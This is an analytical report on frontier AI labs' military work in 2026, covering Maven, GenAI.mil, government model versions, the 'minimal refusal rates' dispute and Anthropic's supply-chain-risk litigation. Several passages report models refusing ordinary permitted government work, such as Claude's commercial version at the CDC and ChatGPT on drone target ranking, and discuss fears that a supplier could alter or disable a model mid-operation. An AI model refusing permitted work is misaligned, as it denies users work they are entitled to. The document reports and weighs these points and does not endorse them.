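SpaceX, the owner of xAI, says it is almost always the prime contractor on its government work. As prime contractor, it is responsible if a rocket fails to put a spy satellite in orbit. It launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the National Security Space Launch program in 2025, according to Washington Technology. It also adapts its Starlink satellites into a military network called Starshield, with versions for target tracking, reconnaissance and early missile warning.

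A lab's model doesn't become a complete system just because a prime contractor owns the lab. Grok is one of several options on GenAI.mil, and soldiers also use it in Maven, where Palantir is the integrator. In both places, Grok is a component that the military could remove without replacing anything else.

That would change if SpaceX sold the Pentagon a Starshield service that used Grok to examine satellite images and warn commanders of a missile launch. SpaceX would then supply the sensor, the network and the model, and would be responsible for delivering the warning. It doesn't appear to have sold such a system yet. Of all the frontier labs, xAI has the shortest route to becoming part of a prime's product, because its parent already has the satellites and the contracts. Such a sale would only weakly support Dubach's forecast, though. Dubach expects a lab's own business to draw it into dependence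 on the Pentagon, whereas xAI would have got there because an existing prime bought it.

### How hard it was to remove Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over limits on military use was a rare test of how replaceable a model is, because the government ordered a working model out of its systems for reasons that had little to do with its performance.

At first the Pentagon couldn't do without Claude. President Trump's order of February 27 gave agencies six months to finish switching away from it. The war in Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude there through Maven. Michael later explained that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models, because adding one to a classified system takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud.

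Some users moved much faster. Within days, ten companies in the portfolio of J2 Ventures, a defense investor, had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines wouldn't use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals were calling small defense AI companies that had previously struggled for attention.

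Palantir had the harder job. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A prompt that works reliably with one model may get a worse answer, or one in the wrong format, from another. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

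On September 10 Michael said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago", and he expected the last 10 percent or so of classified work to follow by the end of the month. Trump's six-month deadline had passed two weeks before he spoke, although a court had blocked the order in the meantime. On October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is well placed to know about Maven but less so about other companies' systems. The switch was probably complete, or close to it, by October, although the Pentagon doesn't appear to have confirmed that the last 10 percent moved.

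Nobody seems to have published what it cost. The cost would include Palantir's engineering, security approvals for the new models and time for users to learn them. It isn't clear how much of this the Pentagon paid and how much Palantir covered.

### Whether the replacements were as good

Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he had argued for the switch, and the comparison may have been unfair. Unless someone had loaded a recent Claude onto the classified networks, users were comparing a new version of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

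The best-known evidence on the other side is weak too. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Most of that difference probably comes from the government systems rather than from Claude. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no connection to email, no way to build agents and no access for outside programs, so using ChatGPT at home might have saved nearly as much time.

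No public test compares the models on military tasks. Such a test would give each model the same intelligence reports and have analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Without one, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the replacements were good enough for Maven to keep working.

A frontier model in a military system seems to take months to replace, at least when a few rivals offer models of similar quality. A lab that is the only supplier has bargaining power during those months, as Michael's alarm in January suggests. The next removal should be quicker because Maven's users can now choose among several models. But Claude was mostly answering questions inside someone else's software. If a lab's agents had been running a headquarters' daily work for two years, with access to its files and a record of how its staff liked things done, the military would find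 them much harder to replace.

### Where the value ends up

Palantir has benefited from competition among the labs. Sankar told his interviewer that customers' ability to choose and switch models had driven the company's commercial growth. When models are interchangeable, customers have more reason to pay for software that lets them switch between them.

The Pentagon's decisions support the same conclusion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which brings long-term funding. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system that helps coordinate strikes. Not all of that would go to Palantir, but it is more than ten times the ceiling on a lab's 2025 award. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that it now has about 80,000. *Maven is becoming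 the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the system has already replaced "six, eight, ten" others.

The labs' models may still account for much of Maven's usefulness. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If that single estimate is even roughly right, the models are worth a lot to the military. But the labs can't charge for most of that value while a competitor's model would do nearly as well.

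The opposing view is that capable agents will take over the integrator's work. Much of that work is programming, such as converting one agency's data format into another's, building screens, and breaking a commander's routine into steps. Coding agents are good at this, and according to two people cited by The Star, some of Maven's workflows had already been built with Anthropic's tools. Palantir also sells Maven Logic, which lets users build functions with language models without writing code. An officer who can describe a tool and have it an hour later needs Palantir's engineers less.

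But programming is only part of the job. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office examined the Pentagon's broader effort to connect its forces' data, and found restrictive data rules and duplicated work across the services. A better agent could write the software to connect two databases, but it would still need permission to read them. The official who was so much more productive at home had the same problem, because government systems limited what the AI could access.

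The Pentagon also has a reason to keep the integrator separate from the model supplier, because an integrator that owns a model has an incentive to favor it even when a rival's is better. Michael has promised that the department will never again depend on a single model, and putting a lab in charge of Maven would make that promise harder to keep. This argument would weaken if one lab's agents became so much better than the rest that the military had to accept the lab's whole system to get them.

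Agents therefore seem more likely to make integration cheaper than to let a lab replace the integrator. This could hurt Palantir too, because if agents can rebuild Maven's workflows cheaply, the Pentagon could use them to move to Anduril's software or do more of the work itself. For now, the Pentagon has several suppliers of models for Maven but only one integrator, so it has reduced its dependence on the labs much more than on Palantir.

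## Government versions of AI models and their approval for classified networks

Anthropic built its Claude Gov models only for American national security agencies, which can use them only in classified environments. The other labs also sell products with "Gov", "Mil" or "for Government" in the name, but a buyer can't tell from the name whether the lab retrained the model or put the public model on more secure servers.

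### What a government version changes

A model's behavior depends mostly on its weights. Everything around the weights is the wrapper: the servers, the login system, the chat window, and any filters or standing instructions that the company adds. A government version can change any of the following:

- **Hosting.** The military's ChatGPT runs in an environment separate from the commercial one because it handles sensitive data, a defense official explains in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).
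- **Access.** Administrators control who can log in, and the system has to keep track of each user's security conditions.
- **Data handling.** OpenAI says that what military users type stays inside the government environment and that it won't train its public models on it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*.
- **Refusals.** Public models turn down some requests that are ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, won't help choose which targets a drone should strike first, as The Intercept found.
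- **Tuning.** The lab trains the model further on examples of the customer's kind of work, such as intelligence reports.

Tuning changes a model's weights, while hosting, access and data handling are part of the system around the model. Either can cause refusals. A lab can train the model to refuse less, rewrite its system prompt or loosen a filter, so a lab that advertises fewer refusals hasn't necessarily made a new model.

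Claude Gov is the clearest case of a government model with different weights from the commercial version. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes a "custom fine-tuned" Claude for classified networks. This version is less likely to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* adds that the models are better at important languages and dialects and at interpreting cybersecurity data. They can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

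The public evidence on the other labs is thinner:

| Version | Known changes | Do the weights differ from the public model? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Fewer refusals; tuning for intelligence, languages and cybersecurity | Yes |
| ChatGPT Gov (2025) | Runs in Microsoft's commercial or government cloud, with extra administrative controls | Probably not |
| ChatGPT Mil (2026) | Separate environment and added security functions | Unclear |
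| Gemini for Government | Military chat interface and added security functions | Unclear |
| Grok for Government | Customizable workspaces, saved projects and reusable "playbooks" | Unclear |

ChatGPT Gov looks like a wrapper, judging by its description in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). A defense official said that ChatGPT Mil, its military successor, was "separate from the commercial model", but the official was talking about where the data goes and may have meant only that the servers are separate. None of the Grok features described in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* would require new weights.

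The versions on classified networks may differ more. The 2025 agreements with all four labs envisage "iterative refinement" of their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept. That could mean retraining the models or giving them better instructions.

### How a model gets approved

A model can't run on a military network until a government official accepts the security risk in writing. For a model in the cloud, there are normally three stages:

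1. **FedRAMP.** The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program sets common security rules for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. An independent assessor tests the service, checking such things as encryption, logins and recovery after an attack. Once the service passes, other agencies can reuse the results.
2. **Impact Level.** The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, checks the service against extra military requirements. If the service meets them, DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization for a particular level.
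3. **Authorization to operate (ATO).** The organization that will run the system has its own authorizing official, a senior officer or civilian. This official weighs the remaining weaknesses and either signs the ATO or refuses. An ATO usually lasts a few years at most, and the official can attach conditions or withdraw it early.

FedRAMP doesn't cover classified systems. A lab usually gets its model onto those systems by hosting it in a cloud already approved for Secret data, such as Amazon's. The lab can then rely on the host's guards, encryption and network controls, and the authorizing official can concentrate on what the model adds.

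A former defense official who took part in the tests for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. These steps don't establish that the model's answers are right. An authorization to operate (ATO) means that an official has accepted the security risk, but the model can still make errors, such as misreading a satellite photograph.

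Anthropic says it started building the infrastructure and seeking the approvals for government work in 2023. In 2024 it became the first frontier lab to work with the Department of Energy on testing a model in a top secret environment. This early start helps explain why Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the start of 2026. It also supports Dubach's point that the first lab through the process gains an advantage. But that advantage didn't last long once the Pentagon wanted other suppliers.

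### When a new model comes out every few months

The approval process suits software that changes slowly. An authorizing official approves a particular system, and a major change can require another review. It's unclear whether new weights count as a major change, since the servers and logins stay the same but the model may behave quite differently. If the lab also tunes a government version, it has to repeat the tuning for each new public model or leave the military on the old one.

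Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how long a particular model really takes. The best available evidence is how long new products took to arrive:

| Product | Starting point | In use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement on February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
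| Grok on GenAI.mil | Agreement in about December 2025 | August 31, 2026 | More than 8 months |
| ChatGPT on classified networks | Deal on February 27, 2026 | Between early June and early September 2026 | About 3 to 6 months |

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives the first starting date. In June an OpenAI official still expected ChatGPT to launch on GenAI.mil in early July, but it launched about eight weeks later than that. These delays include time spent negotiating terms, setting up accounts and building the environment. The Pentagon should not have to repeat any of that work in full for an upgrade, but to meet the 30-day target, an upgrade would still have to take about a seventh of the time ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil.

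ChatGPT seems to have reached classified users before unclassified ones. According to Emil Michael, Maven had moved off Claude months before September, and its users already had newer versions of ChatGPT. The unclassified portal did not get ChatGPT until August 31. Maven already had Palantir's software around the model and far fewer users, whereas ChatGPT Mil had to be ready for 3 million people. Urgency probably mattered too, because the Pentagon had ordered Claude out of its classified systems. So a network's classification level may not be the main cause of delay.

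Michael also told Vincent that the leading AI model changes every month, and maybe every week. At that rate, military users will often use a model that civilians have already replaced.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports, such as one by the German broadcaster DW, named seven and left out Oracle.

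Of the eight companies, only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google are frontier labs in the sense used here. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models, while Nvidia and the startup Reflection supply open-weight models. The Pentagon was therefore signing up suppliers for several layers of a system, and some of them are likely to work together more than they compete.

The agreements allow "lawful operational use", but the Pentagon didn't publish their text. Senator Warren asked for the text by July 20. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and how the department compares the accuracy of different models before choosing one for a job. No reply appears to be public.

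An agreement doesn't include an ATO, so the announcement is better evidence that the Pentagon wanted a choice of suppliers than of which models its staff could use. In September, when Michael described Maven's experience with the replacements for Claude, he mentioned only ChatGPT and Grok.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Gemini as its only model. Hegseth called it "the future of American warfare". According to 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*, it appeared to be a custom chat interface for Gemini that could handle some sensitive but unclassified data.

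GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million by mid-June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. It had passed one million within two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). At the start of July it had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the 3 million people who could use it (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

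Constantin calls the June figure "daily users", which is hard to believe. The Pentagon's February figure was for unique users, which normally means people who have logged in at least once. In May the Pentagon said that 1.3 million people had written "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 90 million prompts would be about 70 per person, or three to four a week. Some of those people had just joined, and others probably used it heavily, but most can't have used it every day.

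ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini on the portal on August 31, 2026, both approved for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms, Vincent reports. One defense official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat, and OpenAI said ChatGPT needed too much computing power and connectivity to be suitable for it.

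The official who worked much faster with Claude at home was complaining about limits of the wrapper, such as the lack of agents, which a better model wouldn't remove. But the Pentagon claimed in May that users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and in July its staff were teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the Pentagon counts a saved set of instructions as an agent, whereas the official wanted software that could read an inbox and act on it.

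Another official told Vincent that staff may not submit work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which seems reasonable. But orders like this raise the number of users whether or not the tool saves anyone time.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI may never have agreed to build the most contested government version of an AI model. Through its lawsuit, The Intercept obtained contract papers that included a modification of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, labeled P00003. The modification listed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" as work for OpenAI to deliver, and defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026, but it is unclear whether the signed version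 contained that phrase.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received had a draft label. What happened next was confusing:

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
2. The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the document, the lawyer told the news site to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.
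3. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon special assistant, said that the document might be a draft but that he wasn't sure. He promised to explain how the mistake had happened, then stopped replying.
4. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The government would send the correct one, but the lawyer couldn't say when.
5. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

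OpenAI's spokesman was more specific, saying that the Pentagon had proposed the wording and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Neither party gave The Intercept the final text at the time, and no later release appears to have settled the matter.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since companies often strike out a customer's wording and agencies do release the wrong file. Even if it is true, the Pentagon asked for such a model. The February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, also keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it. OpenAI may therefore have agreed to develop special models while refusing to promise a low refusal rate. The redaction makes it impossible to tell how these models would differ from OpenAI's standard ones.

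Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. That is possible, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was asked to do. If a model refused one of 1,000 routine intelligence tasks in a Pentagon test, its refusal rate would be 0.1 percent, even if it would refuse every request to plan an illegal strike. A model with no safeguards could have the same rate. The released document doesn't describe the tasks, so "minimal refusal" could apply to either kind of model.

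The Pentagon's underlying request is also less unusual than its wording suggests. Anthropic advertised fewer refusals on classified material as a benefit of Claude Gov, and an analyst can't do much with a model that refuses questions because they mention missiles. But Anthropic named some of the subjects on which Claude Gov refuses less, while the Pentagon's wording had no stated limit.

### Are these products made for one customer?

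Claude Gov comes closest to meeting the third mark of a prime contractor, and meets it in part, because Anthropic trained it for national security agencies and sells it to nobody else. But it is more like a police car, which a carmaker adapts from a model it already sells to the public, than an F-35. When the Pentagon moved off Claude, Anthropic lost a customer for the tuned version but continued to sell the underlying model to everyone else.

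ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government look even more like ordinary commercial products, at least on unclassified networks. Cloud companies already offer banks and hospitals separate environments with strict access controls, and doing so doesn't make these companies banking or hospital contractors.

The Pentagon also can't easily get the latest model within 30 days if it wants one very different from the public version, because the lab would have to redo its changes for each new public model. This supports the commercial-supplier forecast.

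Large-scale training on classified data could change that. A model can sometimes reproduce its training data, so the government would probably have to classify the resulting weights. The lab could then sell that model only to the government, couldn't freely reuse it in its public products, and would need cleared staff to maintain it.

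## Who decides how the military may use a model

A lab and the military may disagree about how the military can use a model, even after the lab has tuned it for them and put it on a classified network. Labs have usually settled this through a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers agree to. The Pentagon now wants an "any lawful use" term instead, which would let the military use a model for any purpose the law allows, whatever the lab's policy says. In practice, this moves decisions from the lab's policy staff to the Pentagon's lawyers, who are the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and a court may never review their judgment.

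### The January directive and the February deadline

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop every restriction on military use. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 9, 2026, made this a requirement for every AI contract.

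Anthropic kept its last two restrictions for different reasons. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. More reliable models would weaken the first objection but not the second.

Mass surveillance might also be legal. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI model could study such records for millions of people, which human analysts could never do. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

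A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either use, Fox News reported. If so, the two restrictions would have constrained the military little. The department fought them partly because of a meeting on December 4, 2025. Emil Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him there that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

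In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. That could be accurate, and the exceptions could still draw the company into operational decisions, because someone has to decide whether a particular job falls into a banned category. If only the company can waive the ban, the military might have to call its executives for permission during an attack.

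When Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on February 24, he also called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account that the government hasn't disputed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one. Anthropic rejected the ultimatum on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against the company about an hour apart.

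### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, and the differences between them help explain why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
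| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court heard the case | The federal district court in Northern California | The D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld (September 25) |

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He thought the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role, became hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here."

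### The ruling in California

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it did not rebut the evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it.

The government still said it couldn't trust the company. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism and held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, and that the company didn't meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

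The government's later actions were some of the best evidence for Lin's view. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. Officials who really expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would be unlikely to do that. Lin added that the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier.

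### Judge Katsas's majority opinion

Four weeks later, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but he thought the 2018 act covered more. He reasoned roughly as follows:

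1. **Definition.** To "manipulate" a product means to skillfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" a function means to decline to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive. Anthropic controls what Claude will do, so its good intentions don't matter.
2. **Evidence.** Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, recounts. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad.
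3. **Future versions.** It didn't matter that Anthropic had no kill switch. The company shapes each new version through training, and the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".
4. **Alternatives.** Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic. He didn't have to study every use of Claude by every contractor first.
5. **Notice.** If Hegseth was wrong to skip advance notice, the error did no harm. Anthropic saw the Pentagon's materials on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth turned down its request to reconsider on June 3.
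6. **Free speech.** The Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The majority also deferred heavily to the government on national security. It wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

Katsas and Lin seem to contradict each other on free speech. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had risen. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he would probably not have excluded Anthropic if it had signed. That supports Katsas, but only on why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The government also told civilian agencies to drop Claude and contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and retaliation explains those wider penalties, which were part of Lin's case, better than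 the contract dispute does.

The evidence that Claude refused government tasks is limited. The California record describes one episode, in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. This shows that training can interfere with a government user's work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less.

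### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with the majority about the definition. She thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". By the same reasoning, a museum rule against "stealing, defacing or otherwise handling" the paintings presumably doesn't apply to the curator who hangs them. Henderson concluded from the text and its legislative history that Congress was worried about people who subvert a product through deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract.

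She also objected that, under the majority's reasoning, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the ruling treats ordinary, openly stated license terms as hostile acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated which kinds of threat it meant.

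The wording of the two laws does support Katsas. The 2018 act uses "any person" where Section 3252 uses "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". But his definitions are broad enough to cover almost any software license. Under them, a company that sells the Pentagon 1,000 accounts and won't open a 1,001st is also controlling a product and declining to allow a function. The majority would presumably trust Pentagon officials to use this very broad power sensibly and not call that a security risk.

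### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

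Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it reversed panels that had sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, though, and the court turns down most such requests. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's February 27 agreement for classified networks let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions. The contract extracts it then published tied most of these limits to existing law. On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance.

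| Subject | OpenAI's published terms, in outline | Do they add to existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (February) | The model won't independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Very little |
| High-stakes decisions (February) | The model won't take over decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Very little |
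| Surveillance (February) | Intelligence work must follow the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and Pentagon rules | Very little |
| Surveillance (March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with personal data bought from companies | Yes, because buying and analyzing such data can be legal |
| Intelligence agencies (March) | The NSA and similar agencies can't use the service unless the parties change the contract | Yes, until they change it |

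The military writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, so a limit that depends on this policy may not restrict the military much. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting the rules. The wording partly supports this, because it cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date. But that directive permits such weapons under certain conditions, so OpenAI's limit is much weaker than Anthropic's exception, which would have kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

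The March wording on surveillance restricts the military more than the February version. It covers data bought from brokers, which was the clearest gap in the earlier wording. Its main weakness is the word "intentionally", which may allow the military to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

A limit also does little good if the lab can't tell when someone breaks it. OpenAI says it will provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and have engineers with security clearances involved. Anthropic supplied Maven through Palantir and couldn't see the prompts, so OpenAI might notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but OpenAI may be better able to enforce its own. It's hard to say how much better, because the government redacted the oversight section of OpenAI's contract before releasing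 it.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also weakens OpenAI's limits. If the Pentagon's lawyers decided that some use of purchased data was lawful and OpenAI refused it under the March terms, OpenAI would, on Katsas's reading, be declining to allow a function of its product. Hegseth could then try to exclude it too. OpenAI would have a better defense than Anthropic did because the Pentagon agreed to the March terms, but the majority's definition doesn't depend on whether the customer agreed to a restriction.

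### The comparison with arms makers

The government argues that an arms maker doesn't choose how the military uses its weapons. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control over military operations belongs to the government, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only brief on the government's side at the D.C. Circuit, argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. There is also a democratic argument for government control, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a lab's executives.

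The usual reply is that a lab, unlike a missile manufacturer, stays involved with its product after delivery. The lab trains the next version, knows where the model tends to fail, and may have engineers working beside the people who use it. On this view, the lab shares responsibility for what the military does with the model, so it should be able to set conditions. The strength of each argument depends on what the supplier can see and do after delivery.

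Lockheed Martin keeps working on the F-35 after selling it. When a major upgrade ran late, the Pentagon refused delivery of new jets for about a year from July 2023. Lockheed therefore has a good deal of knowledge and some influence, but hardly anyone thinks it should be able to veto an air strike. So a supplier's continuing involvement can't by itself justify a veto.

Aircraft makers restrict pilots through flight-control software, which in many modern jets prevents turns tight enough to damage the aircraft. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is similar, because it is mostly about what the product can do reliably. But an air force helps set a jet's limits and can decide to accept more risk. Anthropic's objection to surveillance has no real equivalent for jets, because a jet can't search the location records of millions of people.

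In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, around the port of Sevastopol in Crimea. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The argument about shared responsibility is very persuasive here because SpaceX knew what the request was for and its decision took effect at once.

The government's argument is also strongest here, because soldiers who lose their connection during an attack may die. Both arguments get stronger as the supplier keeps more control, because the supplier becomes more responsible for the result and the military has more reason to stop it from acting alone. A contract could resolve part of this conflict by guaranteeing that the supplier won't cut off service during an operation, while still ruling out certain uses in advance.

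Both arguments are weaker when the model runs on an isolated classified network. Anthropic can't see the prompts or turn the model off. To change the model, it has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Michael's fear that Claude would stop working during a war applies much more to a satellite service than to a model on this kind of network. But Anthropic can't do much about a use it objects to if it doesn't know what the military is doing.

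The lab still influences how the military uses its model, because an "any lawful use" term doesn't remove the refusals the lab trained into it. The lab also decides whether to supply a newer version and how to train it. Katsas was right that a military that wants up-to-date models needs the lab's continued cooperation. But the old model keeps working without it, and the Pentagon moved Maven to other models within months. The risk that a lab stops cooperating is a good reason to have several suppliers. It is a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in any of their Pentagon work, although a contractor that builds its software around Claude could unintentionally leave the military dependent on Anthropic.

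OpenAI's arrangement might be closer to the satellite case than Anthropic's was. If its engineers can change filters or settings inside the classified network, OpenAI has more power over a running system than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon were mainly worried about suppliers interfering in operations, it would have to watch OpenAI at least as closely.

### What this means for a lab's independence

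If both rulings stand, a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose its defense work, including work through contractors, but should be able to keep its other customers. Lin ruled against the ban on commercial dealings with contractors, and the government had already conceded in court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. Either ruling could still change on appeal.

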